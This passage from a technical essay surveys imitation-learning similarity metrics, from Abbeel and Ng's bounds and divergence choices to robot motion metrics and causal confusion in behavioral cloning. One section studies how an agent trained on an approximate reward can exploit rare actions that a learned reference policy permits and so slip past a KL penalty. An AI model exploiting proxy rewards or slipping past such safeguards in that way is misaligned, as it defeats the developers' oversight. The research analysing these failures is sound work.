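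Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the weights under which the demonstrator most outperforms every policy found so far, then trains a new policy on those weights. It repeats this until no weighting leaves a gap above $\epsilon$. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer examine the resulting policies and pick an acceptable one, which makes the outcome depend on the designer's priorities again. Alternatively, the agent can choose a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make its averages match the demonstrator's.

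With this random mixing, an agent can match the demonstrator's averages while behaving very differently. Suppose one feature is the time gap to the car ahead, and the demonstrator keeps it at two seconds. An agent that flips a coin before each trip to choose between a gap of 0.2 seconds and one of 3.8 seconds has the same average. The two are equally good for any goal that is linear in the gap, but crash risk isn't linear, and this agent tailgates on half its trips. To detect this, the features need to include the gap in a different form, such as whether it is under one second.

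Protecting more features also takes more data. Abbeel and Ng prove that $\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations suffice for $k$ features, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence, the bound is about 5,300 demonstrations for five features and about 12,000 for ten. These are worst-case figures, and an easy task may need far fewer.

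### The spills that nobody listed

Suppose a robot pours coffee for an owner who cares equally about filling cups and avoiding spills, so the true reward for each pour is 0.5 for a full cup minus 0.5 for a spill. The demonstrator fills the cup in 95% of pours and spills in 2%. Only two policies are feasible.

| Policy | Cup full | Spills | Distance, cups only | Distance, cups and spills | Value lost per pour |
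|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 2% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Hasty | 95% | 60% | 0 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

If the designer lists only full cups, the hasty robot matches the demonstrator perfectly but loses more than half of the demonstrator's value of 0.465 per pour. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the true reward isn't a function of the listed feature. Abbeel and Ng give a weaker bound for such cases, in which the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features can't express. They call this graceful degradation, which is a fair description when the missing part is small, but here that part can reach 0.5 on a single pour, more than the demonstrator earns.

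Adding spills to the list fixes this example without anyone stating how bad a spill is, but weights are sometimes still needed. Suppose one robot fills 85% of cups and spills in 2% of pours, while another fills 95% and spills in 10%. Their distances from the demonstrator are 0.10 and 0.08, so the second counts as the better copy. An owner with a pale carpet, who puts a weight of 0.2 on cups and 0.8 on spills, loses 0.02 per pour with the first robot and 0.064 with the second. The larger loss is still within the theorem's guarantee of 0.08, but that guarantee doesn't determine which robot the owner would choose.

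### A metric as a list of possible goals

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, extend the same reasoning beyond weighted sums. Let $J$ be the expected total reward and $\mathcal F$ a class of functions that contains the negative of each of its members. If the true reward is in the class, then

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) \;\le\; \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_t f(s_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

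where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The right side is the worst gap over everything in the class, and the gap in true reward is one of the candidates, so it can't be larger. If the true reward is outside the class, the inequality can fail, as it does with the spills.

If the class contains weighted sums of listed features, with a weight vector of limited length, the metric is Abbeel and Ng's distance. Ke and colleagues mention that other classes give total variation and the earth mover's distance, a form of optimal transport. Total variation allows every bounded function. Optimal transport allows only functions that change no faster than the ground cost, so it guarantees almost nothing for a goal that depends on differences that are tiny under that cost. Choosing such a metric means choosing which goals the agent should serve nearly as well as the demonstrator does, in case one of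 them is the real goal.

A small KL divergence protects every bounded goal, because total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the divergence between whole attempts is 0.02 nats, no reward can differ on average by more than a tenth of its range. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, the largest value total variation can take. Both robots in Christiano's blocks example scored above 4 under forward KL, so the bound guarantees nothing about them. Protecting every goal also may not be best, because it includes trivial goals, and a robot that can't be fast fails badly on those that depend only on speed.

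Swamy and colleagues also show that the limit on the agent's loss depends on where the designer compares it with the demonstrator. In one of their examples, a single wrong step takes the agent over a cliff, where it stays. Comparing everything that happens during the agent's own attempts includes all the time it spends at the bottom, while comparing actions in the demonstrator's recorded situations includes none of it, because the demonstrator was never there. With an average error of $\epsilon$ per step over $T$ steps, the loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon T$ for the first comparison and $\epsilon T^2$ for the second. For an error of 0.001 and 100 steps, these are 0.1 and 10, leaving out constants. If the demonstrator can advise the agent in the situations the agent reaches, the bound is $\epsilon HT$, where $H$ is roughly how many steps the demonstrator needs to recover from a mistake.

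One measure makes this kind of bound exact. *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the designer could score each action by how much worse things go if the agent takes it and the demonstrator then takes over. The sum of these scores over the agent's attempts equals the value lost. But computing them requires knowing or estimating the costs, which may be inconvenient or complicated, so designers usually minimize a divergence instead. Multiplied by a constant for how much a single action could matter, the divergence gives an upper bound on the value lost. The constant has to cover the worst action, so a slip in a greeting can count as much as a slip in a drug dose.

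### Going left, going right and hitting the tree

When no feasible policy comes close to the demonstrator, bounds like these guarantee little, and the choice of divergence determines which imperfect policy the agent favors. In the tree example, squared error and forward KL favored policies that hit the tree, while reverse KL favored committing to one side. The effect of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is harder to predict.

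The smallest test that Ke and colleagues ran has three actions. The demonstrator takes two of them equally often and never takes the third, which represents hitting the tree. The agent can always go left, always go right, or adopt a mixed policy that goes left and right equally often and hits the tree the rest of the time. Always going left has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.216 nats from the demonstrator, and the mixed policy has a lower divergence whenever it hits the tree in fewer than half of its drives. Total variation has the same threshold, so by both measures a mixed policy that crashes 49% of the time is a better imitation than always passing safely on the left.

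Ke and colleagues found the same pattern on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the center, which the demonstrator avoids by going around either side. They listed every policy in their class and computed the divergences exactly. The best policy under reverse KL took one of the demonstrator's routes, while the best under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon went between the two routes.

These results concern exact divergences, but in larger problems designers have to estimate the divergence from samples. Ke and colleagues use a lower bound as their estimate, and they warn that estimating reverse KL correctly may take exponentially many samples. On simulated robots, they had to mix in some of the true reward before training converged reliably with either reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon. Reverse KL then did better than Jensen-Shannon on three of the six robots and about as well on the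 rest. The demonstrators in these experiments and in those of Ghasemipour and colleagues had only one way of moving, so neither set of experiments shows what happens when a complex robot has to choose between two good routes.

### What log loss guarantees

Most imitation of text uses log loss, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give it an unusually strong guarantee. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and is one of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies. After $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest log loss satisfies

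$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward an attempt can earn. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the loss is at most 1.4% of $R$. The bound covers any reward within that range, so nobody has to list features.

The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. The standard analysis of cloning counts the share of steps on which the agent picks the wrong action, and its bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. Foster and colleagues avoid this by asking whether the agent departs from the demonstrator at any point in an attempt. Until the first departure, the two are in the same situations, so the chance of a departure is the same whether we follow the agent or the demonstrator. An attempt with a departure loses at most $R$, however early the departure occurs, and low log loss over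 whole attempts keeps departures rare. The number of candidates can still grow with the length of the task if the agent uses a separate rule at every step, but a language model uses one network throughout.

If the demonstrator sometimes acts at random, the guarantee weakens. The error then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general.

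The guarantee mainly assumes that the demonstrator is among the candidates, which is the case where all strict divergences agree given enough data. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect log loss to reach a perfect copy quickly when one is available, but no reason to trust how log loss ranks imperfect copies. Foster and colleagues extend some of their results to agents that can't represent the demonstrator, but leave a thorough study of that case to later work.

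### Continuous actions

A robot arm raises a further difficulty because its actions are continuous. Under total variation, two agents that always turn a joint to 20 and 20.001 degrees are as far apart as any two agents can be. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that a learner can't get close to a deterministic demonstrator under total variation or the related distance that Foster and colleagues use. Designers therefore have to use a measure that treats nearby actions as nearly the same, such as squared error, and the guarantee for log loss no longer applies.

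Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when disturbances to the system die out on their own and the demonstrator's actions vary smoothly with the situation. For example, an error of a tenth of a millimeter that grows by 10% per step exceeds a meter after 100 steps. The result applies to any method that learns only from recordings and produces a similarly smooth, simple policy, so changing the loss function doesn't help.

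The proof uses two possible systems, each with a demonstrator that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other. The recordings don't show which system the agent is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would be a poor imitation. Any simple policy that resembles the demonstrator closely enough on the recordings destabilizes one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, random and zero control inputs caused larger errors at first, but the errors didn't accumulate, and these inputs eventually did better than every learned policy.

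This is a worst case built for the proof. Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot, also with continuous actions, and found that its performance relative to the demonstrator didn't get worse on longer tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues describe ways to avoid the problem, including policies that commit to several actions at a time and demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations. But they prove that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

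### Inferring the goal instead

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains a policy to pursue it. A common version, in which the policy also earns a bonus for randomness, still relies on a similarity metric. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data, finding the reward in this version is equivalent to minimizing log loss over the policies that the available rewards can produce. The metric is therefore still forward KL, and the method differs from ordinary log-loss imitation only in which policies it considers.

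For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the gap between the learned policy's forward KL and the best candidate's shrinks at a rate of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning, which measured the error differently, had a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. A hundred times as many demonstrations therefore shrinks the error bound by a factor of about 100 instead of 10.

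The result holds even if none of the available rewards explains the demonstrator. The agent then quickly approaches the candidate closest in forward KL, but more data doesn't close the remaining gap. If the features of the coffee task leave out spills, the inferred reward won't penalize them, however many careful demonstrations the agent sees, unless spilling also keeps the cup from filling.

### Penalties for straying from a reference policy

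Developers also use similarity as a safeguard. They take a policy trained by imitation, train it further on a reward $r$ that only approximates what they want, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original, or reference, policy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is reverse KL, which was the cautious choice in the tree example, but it grows only with the logarithm of how rarely the reference policy would take an action. If the agent always takes an action to which the reference policy gives a probability of one in a million, the KL is 13.8 nats, which is less than 0.03 nats per token over a 500-token answer.

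In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that penalizing an advanced agent for diverging from a reference policy is unreliable when that policy is itself a learned imitator. A careful predictor of human behavior is never certain, so it assigns some probability to actions no human would take. If the agent finds those actions rewarding, the reward can outweigh the penalty. This argument is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's later defense of pure imitation, since a pure imitator has no reward that would make it seek out those actions.

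The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare behavior much more heavily:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \frac{(\pi(x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

Suppose the reference policy does something disastrous once in a million attempts, and the approximate reward happens to rate it highly. An agent limited to a KL divergence of 1 can do it in about one attempt in ten. If the limit is a chi-squared divergence of 1, it can do it in only about one in a thousand. More generally, let $f$ be the error in the approximate reward. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

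$$|\mathbb{E}_\pi f - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}} f| \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(f)},$$

so if the error varies little across the reference policy's behavior, a limit on chi-squared keeps it from growing much. The same limit holds back useful novelty, because a good idea that the reference policy would have once in a million attempts costs as much as the disaster.

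In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommend replacing the usual KL penalty on the agent's choice of actions with a chi-squared penalty on the situations it visits and what it does there. The situations matter because a robot on a narrow ledge that steers very slightly to the left at every step will end up over the edge, even if each action is one the reference policy would often take.

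## Robot experiments with hand-set metrics

Robots often can't copy a movement exactly because their bodies differ from the demonstrator's. In robotics, the correspondence problem is the task of finding actions for one body that correspond to what another body did. Solving it requires a definition of "correspond". In the experiments below, the designers wrote that definition as a formula, so readers can inspect the priorities it sets.

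### Actions, states and effects

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Action, State and Effect Metrics for Robot Imitation*, distinguish three aspects of behavior that a robot can match. A state is a posture, an action is the change from one posture to the next, and an effect is a change in where the robot is or in the objects around it. If $S_j$ is the angle of joint $j$ and $A_j$ is the change in that angle, the simplest metrics for a demonstrator $\alpha$ and an imitator $\beta$ are

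$$\mu_{\text{state}} = \sum_j |S_j^{\alpha} - S_j^{\beta}|, \qquad \mu_{\text{action}} = \sum_j |A_j^{\alpha} - A_j^{\beta}|.$$

A robot that starts with its arm 10 degrees too high and then copies every movement perfectly has no action error, but its state error stays at 10 degrees.

These sums assume that both bodies have the same joints. When the bodies differ, the designer fills in a matrix of weights that sets how strongly each of the demonstrator's joints drives each of the imitator's. In one simulated example, a person's arms and legs drive the four legs of a robot dog. In another, the person's right arm moves the dog's neck and head while the left arm moves its tail. Each can be a perfect imitation under its own matrix. A column of zeros removes one of the imitator's joints from the comparison.

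In *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn tested how the choice of metric affects behavior, using simulated arms that leave a trail of paint. Their learning system, ALICE, builds a library of the imitator's movements that best match each of the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's arm had three segments of 20 units, and at each step every joint could turn 10 degrees either way or stay still. The imitator began with an identical arm, but the researchers shortened its middle segment by one unit after every attempt, until it was half its original length. Under the action metric, the imitator painted a smaller version of the demonstrated pattern. Under the state metric, here the average distance between matching joints, it chose different movements that largely preserved the pattern's shape.

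The effect metric compared the strokes of paint, and it gave very poor results when the researchers changed the length of the whole arm. They explain that a short arm can't make up for the longer strokes of the demonstrator's arm. For example, if a straight 60-unit arm turns all three joints by 10 degrees in the same direction, its tip moves about 21 units, while the tip of a 30-unit arm moves about 10. The imitator's body couldn't produce the results it was supposed to match, although comparing results instead of movements is often sensible. The evidence consists of pictures of the trails, with no error figures to compare the metrics.

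The designer also has to decide how finely to compare behavior. ALICE's other test used chess pieces that imitate each other, such as a knight imitating a queen. The comparison could include every square the queen crossed, each of its moves, or only its total displacement. If the queen returns to its starting square, its total displacement is zero, so a knight scored only on displacement can match it by staying still.

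A similar choice arises over which parts of an arm to compare. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two candidate copies of one pose. In the first, the hand is in exactly the right place but the rest of the arm is positioned quite differently, so the copy is perfect if the metric compares only hand positions. The second has just two links, but it is the better copy if the metric compares the position and direction of every link.

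### One demonstration, three blocks

Alissandrakis and colleagues tried effect metrics on a recording of a person moving three blocks around a table 50 centimeters square. Their system, JABBERWOCKY, computed how simulated robots should repeat the task when two blocks started in different places.

Suppose the person slides a block from the 10-centimeter mark to the 30-centimeter mark, and the robot's block starts at 25. A metric for absolute position is lowest if the robot moves the block 5 centimeters, to 30. A metric for relative displacement is lowest if it moves the block 20 centimeters, to 45. A metric for relative position is lowest if the three blocks form a triangle with the same angles as in the demonstration. In the run they present, the researchers used absolute position for the red block, relative displacement for the green block and relative position for the blue block, and the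 robots satisfied all three metrics.

The right metric depends on the purpose. The researchers give the example of setting a table. A salad bowl belongs in the center, so its absolute position matters, while forks belong next to plates, wherever the plates are. Repeating a place setting for the next guest means making the same displacements from a new starting point. The researchers supplied JABBERWOCKY's metrics in advance rather than having it infer which ones to use. They suggest that repeated demonstrations, or gestures such as pointing, could help a robot work out what to match.

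The robots' abilities also influenced the metric. One of the simulated imitators was a set of three wheeled robots, each standing in for a block. They couldn't follow a path and match the blocks' orientation at the same time, so the researchers left orientation out of the metric used for them.

### DeepMimic's weights

*DeepMimic* (2018) trains simulated characters to perform kicks, spins and flips from recorded motion. The recordings contain poses but not the forces that produced them, so the character has to discover suitable actions by trial and error. At each step, 30 times a second, it earns an imitation reward:

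$$r = 0.65\,r_{\text{pose}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{velocity}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{ends}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{center}}.$$

Each term has the form $\exp(-k \cdot \text{squared error})$, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the error grows. The last column below shows how much reward the character loses for one sample error.

| Term | What it compares | Weight | $k$ | Sample error | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
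| Pose | Joint rotations, in radians | 0.65 | 2 | One joint off by 10 degrees | 0.038 |
| Velocity | Speeds of joint rotation | 0.10 | 0.1 | One joint off by 1 radian per second | 0.010 |
| Limb ends | Positions of hands and feet, in meters | 0.15 | 40 | One hand off by 10 cm | 0.049 |
| Center of mass | Position of the body's center, in meters | 0.10 | 10 | Off by 10 cm | 0.010 |

The weights alone are misleading. The weight on limb ends is only one and a half times the weight on the center of mass, but a 10-centimeter error in a hand's position adds about five times the penalty of the same error in the center of mass, because $k$ is four times as large. The penalty also levels off after about 30 centimeters, rising only from 0.146 for a hand that far out of place to 0.150 for one a meter out.

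These numbers determine what the character does when its body differs from the demonstrator's. Suppose the demonstrator's upper arm and forearm are each 30 centimeters long, the character's are each 25, and the elbow is bent at a right angle. If the character copies the joint angles, its hand stops 7 centimeters short of the demonstrated point. To reach that point, it must change the elbow angle by about 26 degrees and the shoulder angle by about 13. If everything else matches, the penalty is 0.03 for copying the angles and 0.26 for reaching the point, so training favors copying the angles. This is fine for a dance but not for pressing a button. If the designer swapped the weights on pose and limb ends, the penalties would be 0.12 and 0.06, and training would favor reaching the point.

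*DeepMimic* publishes all of these numbers, so anyone can check and change them, although the section that introduces them doesn't explain why pose gets 0.65. The formula leaves out one important priority, staying upright, which matters far more than any detail of style. If the character's torso or head touches the ground, the attempt ends and the character earns nothing for the remaining time. A fall halfway through a ten-second motion therefore loses up to 150 points, while holding one hand 10 centimeters out of place for the whole motion loses about 15.

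### Replacing the weights

Designers still use rewards of this kind, which require them to notice that a feature matters and write a term for it. *Progressively Learning Heterogeneous Skills in a Unified Latent Space* (2026) trains a character with weighted exponential terms, including one for correct foot contact. *ViT-H* (2026) adds rewards for a humanoid robot's horizontal position and heading so that it follows the path of the recorded motion as well as its poses.

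In *AMOR* (2025), the researchers needed about a day of experiments to tune the weights for one dynamic motion, and they found that different parts of the motion required different weights. They then trained a second policy to adjust the weights from moment to moment. During a sequence with two high punches, this policy sharply raised the weights on tracking at each punch. The researchers no longer had to set each weight, but they still influenced the weights by choosing whether the discriminator that guided the second policy saw 2 frames at a time or 30.

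Other methods replace more of the formula with a discriminator, whose priorities are harder to read than four printed weights. *AMP* (2021) describes the need for a pose error metric as a major limitation of motion tracking and uses a discriminator to judge the motion instead. *MimicKit* (2025), a software library for motion imitation, includes the adversarial differential discriminator, a method from the same year that learns the tracking objective during training. This reduces the work of tuning a reward for every new character and motion. *ADP* (2026) also uses a discriminator, and its imitation reward doesn't directly track the joints or limb ends.

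### A player one pixel wide

Leaving the weights equal can also go wrong, as it does in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. The agent sees each game as a stack of 10-by-10 grids, with separate layers for the player, the enemies, their bullets and so on. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) train agents that learn from both the game's score and recordings of an expert. At each step, the agent looks up recorded situations that resemble its own and learns from what the expert did there.

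Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that if resemblance is measured by counting the pixels that differ, busier layers overwhelm the player's position, which may fill only one or two pixels. Suppose the enemies form a block four rows high and six columns wide. A recording that matches the current situation except that the enemies are one column over differs by eight pixels. If the only difference is that the player is on the opposite side of the screen, the count is two, the same as if the player were one column over. This second recording counts as four times closer, although the expert's next move there is probably no use to the agent.

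To correct this, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give more weight to emptier layers:

$$w_c = 1 + 2\rho_c,$$

where $\rho_c$ is the share of pixels in layer $c$ that are empty, averaged over the two situations. They multiply the number of differing pixels in each layer by its weight and add up the results. This requires no knowledge of the particular game, but it does assume that rare things matter more.

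The correction is too small to change which recording counts as closer in the example. The player's layer is 99% empty and gets a weight of 2.98, while the enemies' layer is 76% empty and gets 2.52. The distances become 6.0 and 20.2, so the recording with the misplaced player is still more than three times closer. To reverse the order, the player's weight would have to be more than four times the enemies' weight, which is impossible because the formula only produces weights between 1 and 3. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis mention that a designer who knows the game could set the weights by hand instead.

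They also discard recordings that aren't similar enough. In the game Space Invaders, raising the required similarity from 85% to 97% increased the agent's final score from 126 to 186. They attribute the size of this effect to how much a single pixel can matter. In this method, the metric only selects the agent's advice. The game's score still defines success, so a poor match wastes advice but doesn't change the agent's goal.

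### Copying the purpose

All of these designers decided in advance what the imitator should match. Zhou and colleagues instead built a benchmark around their four levels of imitation to test whether a robot can work this out by comparing a video of a person with the scene in front of it. The benchmark includes more than 20,000 pairs of human and robot recordings, and the robot isn't told which level it faces. They trained nine models and ran four on real robots, where human judges decided whether each attempt succeeded.

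| Level | What differs from the video | What the robot should preserve | Success on tasks from training | Success on new tasks after a few demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The motion | 54% | 42% |
| L1 | Where the objects are | The objects' final state | 55% | 42% |
| L2 | The objects' look or shape | The task | 54% | 39% |
| L3 | What kind of objects they are | The purpose | 39% | 29% |

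Performance doesn't drop much until the robot has to use a different kind of object. On new tasks, about two thirds of the drop comes from the strongest model, XSkill, which fell from 56% to 29%. A weaker model stayed at 33%.

The drop is hard to interpret. Each level had the same number of demonstrations, so a shortage of examples at L3 doesn't explain it. But an unfamiliar object also has a different weight and shape, and in many of the recorded failures the robot closed or opened its gripper at the wrong moment. A robot could correctly choose a stone to replace a hammer and still drop it. In simulation, where objects are easier to handle, average success on training tasks didn't drop at L3. It was 62%, 57%, 48% and 63% from L0 to L3. Zhou and colleagues explain that simulated substitutes often worked with roughly the strategy the model had already learned, and that L2 was unusually hard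 because they had also switched which arm did the work. They didn't test the effect of the training loss separately, so the results can't show whether a different similarity metric would have helped at L3.

None of the models did well on new tasks without robot demonstrations. The best results were 13% in simulation, scored automatically, and 29% on real robots, scored by the human judges. Because the robots and scoring methods differed, the gap doesn't mean that the judges were more lenient.

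The automated score measures only the result. For pouring from a kettle, it requires enough liquid in the cup and not too much spilled. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out any measure of the motion because a person's path and a robot's can't be matched unambiguously. The human judges watched the person's video next to two robots' attempts. They judged whether each attempt succeeded, rated the quality of each imitation from 0 to 10, and chose the better one. The scale also rewards adaptation. "Partial imitation, no adaptation" is worth 5 points, so a robot that faithfully repeats the motions in a scene where they no longer work is unlikely to get a high mark.

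On the same simulated attempts, the automated success rate and the judges' success rate correlated at 0.86. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automated score is a good, cheap substitute for human judgment. That is reasonable for ranking models that often fail outright, since an attempt that achieves nothing scores badly on both measures. It is less so once most attempts succeed, because a robot that pours smoothly and one that slams the kettle down afterwards can both get full marks from the automated score.

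Zhou and colleagues left out L3 for several tasks with hazardous liquids, such as pouring medication or a laboratory reagent, because a robot that substitutes something else that serves the same purpose could be dangerous.

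## Experiments on cloned policies and the cues they rely on

Behavioral cloning also weights the demonstrator's actions, although nobody sets the weights explicitly. Every recorded step counts equally, as in the tea-making example. If a driver brakes in 2% of frames, an hour recorded at ten frames a second contains 720 braking frames out of 36,000, equivalent to braking 24 times for three seconds each.

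| Policy | Wrong frames | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 720 | 2% |
| Repeats what the driver did one frame earlier | 48 | 0.13% |
| Brakes on time for every hazard, but also taps the brake needlessly in 180 frames | 180 | 0.5% |

The policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only in the first frame each time the driver brakes and the first frame after braking ends, so it has the lowest error. When the policy drives the car, the previous action is its own, so once the car is moving it never brakes.

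### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network is trained on images of the road and dashboard, and an identical network is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but the first network learns to brake only when the light is on. It treats an effect of braking as the cause, so the extra information makes it drive badly.

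De Haan and colleagues used the brake light only as an illustration. Their experiments used simulated tasks: a car climbing a hill, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the demonstrator's previous action in the input. In the games, the previous action appeared as a digit in the corner of the screen. Agents that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that didn't, or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator's actions in unseen recordings better than the other agents did but scored fewer points.

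To find out which inputs mattered, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then let it attempt the task with different subsets hidden and used the rewards to work out which inputs to keep. On the hill and hopping tasks, this method found the right inputs within tens of attempts. In Pong and one other game, it raised the score to that of a comparable agent that never saw the digit. A version that asked the demonstrator what to do, instead of using rewards, didn't work on the games.

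When de Haan and colleagues ran a statistical test for causes on the recordings of the hill task, it wrongly indicated that none of the inputs influenced the demonstrator. They had to let the agent act to find out which cues were good and which were bad.

### Policies that repeat themselves

A policy that isn't given its previous action may still be able to infer it from two successive images, and can then learn to repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this failure the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. (Christiano uses "copycat" for any imitating agent.) They trained clones on demonstrations for six simulated robots and measured how well a small network could predict each robot's next action from its last nine. The clone was more predictable than its demonstrator for all six robots. For the hopping robot, the error in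 predicting the clone's actions was about an eighth of the error for the demonstrator's. Some clones controlling the cheetah robot never started to move.

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and penalized the policy when the prediction succeeded. They let the policy keep any information that the previous and next actions share. On the hopping robot, this penalty raised the error in predicting the demonstrator's next action more than tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but raised the average reward from 293 to 683. The standard loss therefore favors the policy that earns less reward. With a further limit on how much information the policy could use, the reward reached 1,086, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780.

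Codevilla and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. A car standing still in one recorded frame is nearly always standing still in the next, so their cloned cars often stopped and didn't start again, which they called the inertia problem. The inertia problem caused a growing share of failures as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. More recordings of the same kind added many more frames of standing still but not enough variety.

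Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image made it rely less on the speedometer. In an unfamiliar town with new weather and no traffic, its success rate rose from 66% to 90%. The rate was only 24% in dense traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

### Mistaking its own actions for the demonstrator's

Frame weights can't explain every case of repetition. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study a game with five levers, one of which is correct in each round. The demonstrator knows which one and usually pulls it. The agent doesn't know, but after each pull it gets unreliable feedback on whether the lever was correct.

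Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct lever 95% of the time and the feedback is accurate 60% of the time. In the recordings, any lever that has just been pulled is probably correct, so a clone that starts by pulling a lever at random takes its own pull as strong evidence that the lever is correct. It treats that lever as 76 times as likely to be correct as any particular alternative (0.95 against 0.0125). Negative feedback lowers the odds only to about 51 to 1, so the clone pulls the same lever again and becomes even more confident. If the feedback were accurate 99% of the time, a negative result would outweigh the pull and the clone would switch.

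Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In one of their settings, the clone was still right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls, no better than chance. An agent that learned from the feedback but not from its own choices matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback carried any information.

In this game the clone predicts the demonstrator's pulls as well as possible from the history it sees, so weighting some recorded situations more heavily wouldn't change its behavior. The problem is that the clone is trained on histories of the demonstrator's actions but in use sees a history of its own.

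### Is the loss to blame?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues had already argued that this kind of feedback, in which the agent's mistakes change its next inputs, explains the earlier failures too. They rejected the causal explanation because the agent in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe every relevant variable, so cloning would have found the right policy given unlimited data covering every situation. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also describes these experiments as having no explicit hidden cause, but shows that researchers can model them as if they had one, so the disagreement is partly about vocabulary.

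Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning does well on the standard simulated robots. With 25 demonstrations, the cloned cheetah policy scored 4,605, compared with 4,487 for its demonstrator. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor cloning. With stronger optimization and different networks, cloning gave reasonable results, as expected when a network can copy the demonstrator.

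Changing the data while keeping the loss the same is one way to test the feedback explanation. DAgger, a method from 2011, lets the agent act, asks the demonstrator what they would have done in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to the training set. In Wen and colleagues' 2020 experiments, 1,000 such questions raised the simulated walker's reward from 592 to 2,170, close to the demonstrator's 2,428, even though every step still had the same weight. Swamy and colleagues found that a cloned cheetah and ant performed worse when they could see their last five steps, while agents trained with DAgger did not decline sharply.

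The opposite test keeps the recordings and changes how much each frame counts in training. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) first trained a small network to predict the driver's next action from past actions alone. They then gave more weight to the frames where it failed, because those were likely to be moments when the driver responded to something, such as a light turning green. They tested the resulting policies in heavy CARLA traffic, with and without the car's speed as an input.

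| Policy | Success, speed given | Success, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the latest image | 43% | 9% |
| Sees past images, equal weights | 33% | 26% |
| Sees past images, key frames weighted | 43% | 37% |
| Sees past images, equal weights, 120,000 DAgger questions | 35% | 28% |

Changing the weights improved the policy more than asking the demonstrator 120,000 questions did. When the policy was given the speed, however, changing the weights only made it as good as a policy that ignored the past. The reweighted policy drove better than the equally weighted one, although its average error on unseen recordings was slightly higher. It made fewer errors at the key frames and more elsewhere, as the researchers intended.

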